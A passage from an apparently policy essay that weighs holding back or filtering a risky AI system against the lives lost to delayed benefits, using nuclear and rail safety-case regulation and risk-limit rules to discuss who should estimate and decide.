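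The rules' agreement depends on the filter being precise. Suppose the filter refused every biology request for a year, scientists could work around only half of the refusals, and it prevented all 100,000 expected deaths from misuse. D would be about 1.55 million. The rule that ignores society's benefits would still keep the filter. The even count would drop it, and so would the risk-limit rule, because the risk per person, about 1 in 80,000 a year, is below the limit. The ratio of D to deaths prevented would be 15.5, which is above the threshold with k at 10, but not by HSE's factor of 3.

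The rules also agree on the hold when D is 310,000, but the even count supports it only weakly. D is 39 per cent of A, just over a third, so trebling D would reverse the result. When D is 3.1 million, only the even count favours release, and it would still do so if D were a third as large.

Under both estimates, the risk-limit rule requires the hold because the system's risk to each person, about 1 in 6,700, is above the limit, though only by a factor of 1.5. If the starting risk were 0.009 per cent, the decision would instead depend on counting lives, and a D of 3.1 million would favour release.

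The answer depends heavily on which limit is used. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year or more. Even after the hold, the system's chance of killing everyone would be 500 times that limit, and the filtered model's chance of causing a pandemic would be 10,000 times it, so neither developer could release its system. HSE's limit per person has the opposite weakness, since it would allow a 1 in 500 yearly chance of 50 million deaths.

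A narrower safeguard reduces the disagreement over the hold more than any of the rules does. Suppose, as before, that access for vetted medical researchers preserves four-fifths of the benefits, but that it also gives up a tenth of the protection. The expected deaths from AI and delay together would then be:

| Option | D = 310,000 | D = 3.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
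| Full hold | 710,000 | 3.5 million |
| Hold with vetted access | 542,000 | 1.1 million |

The hold with vetted access has the lowest total in both columns, although its lead over immediate release is very small when D is high. The developer would choose it under an even count, and also under the risk-limit rule, because the remaining risk is below the limit. With k at 10, the developer could choose it over the full hold only on the higher estimate, where the full hold would prevent 80,000 more deaths from AI but lead to about 2.5 million more deaths from delay. The rule that ignores society's benefits would always require the full hold, which is a strong reason not to use it here.

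### Decide who decides

British nuclear regulation separates the judgement of whether an operator has complied with its duty to reduce risk from the regulator's overall decision, and an AI regulator could do the same. According to the UK government's nuclear guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts only the risk and sacrifice of the operator's own business when it judges compliance. ONR's overall decision can take account of some wider factors, such as the effect on risk across several operators, and an operator that does not fully comply may still receive permission to continue. Environmental regulators, by contrast, can consider wider social and economic effects when they judge compliance itself.

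ONR applies its boundary strictly. A nuclear site's case may not include an adjacent site's sacrifice unless the same company owns both. Losses to hospitals and drug companies would therefore count only in an AI regulator's wider decision.

However, ONR may weigh wider factors only if it has the ability and the authority to do so. Engineers who can judge whether a filter works may know little about how quickly a drug gets through trials. It would be sensible for a technical reviewer to check A and the developer's costs, for health experts to check D, and for a body that answers to the public to weigh their findings against each other. The technical reviewer could decide clear cases, such as the precise filter, alone. Cases where D is between a third of A and three times A need the public body, because they can't be decided from the numbers.

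Courts should ultimately decide whether a developer has met a legal duty, as they do for nuclear operators. But where the danger is extinction, any challenge would have to come before release.

### When the developer estimates the benefits

The developer has a commercial reason to make D large and A small, and it also knows the most about both. Partly because of this knowledge, Buhl and colleagues think making developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe is efficient. But they warn that a weak case may pass because review is subjective, and that a regulator may come to rely on the industry for information.

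Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, cited by Habli and colleagues, highlighted how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. A developer that calculated lost cures after choosing a release date would run the same risk.

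Independent estimates are the obvious way to test a claim that a safeguard costs too much. Arup's review, for example, compared five of Network Rail's safety programmes and found no common approach to costs and benefits and, except at level crossings, no clear view of which disproportion factors were appropriate. But Network Rail and its regulator jointly appointed Arup, which relied on information from both and accepted no responsibility for its accuracy. Arup also did not assess whether the money had been well spent. Someone reviewing an AI developer's estimates in the same position could find errors in the developer's method but might miss a false input.

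The reviewer would therefore need direct access to refusal records, test results and release plans. Even with that access, an independent reviewer would lack knowledge of systems that do not exist yet. Outside experts also have their own interests. Medical researchers may want fewer restrictions on the tools they use, and people who have spent years warning about AI may find it hard to accept a low estimate of A.

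If a public authority makes the decision, the developer no longer chooses how much risk other people should bear. Governments can be sued, questioned and voted out. But they also want economic growth and military advantage, and public bodies can ignore good estimates, as officials did when they suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. A slow decision would also add to D. If the authority has only the developer's figures, the conflict of interest remains.

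If a developer published both ledgers, A and D, with every input and its range, outsiders could check the figures. They could see whether the developer assumes the same abilities when it estimates cures as when it estimates danger, and whether both match what it tells investors. One objection is that details of how a model could help a terrorist might themselves be dangerous. The developer could publish its estimates and ranges but give the underlying tests only to reviewers. Another objection is that few people would read safety cases because they are long and technical. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators explain individual decisions or submit to audits, which would help readers who cannot check the mathematics.

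Publication also has a drawback for the public, because a claim such as "Our product could save three million lives" is good advertising however uncertain the figure. Developers should therefore have to publish the low end of their estimated range as prominently as the high end.

These remedies work better together. An independent estimate of D is more useful if it is public, and a public decision is easier to challenge if both ledgers are available. Publication is the easiest first step because it needs no new body and gives critics something definite to dispute.

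Regular review would add another check. Godfrey and Hines (2025), in *ORR's review of approaches to assessing the costs and benefits*, recommend that Network Rail reconsider what is reasonably practicable whenever the costs, or the means of achieving the benefits, change significantly. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use a model, after which the developer must write a new safety case. At each review, the reviewer could compare the developer's earlier predictions with what happened. The reviewer still couldn't count deaths from delay, but could count stalled research projects, refused requests and drugs entering trials. If a developer had predicted fifty stalled vaccine projects and could identify only two, it would have to explain why the reviewer should trust its next estimate.
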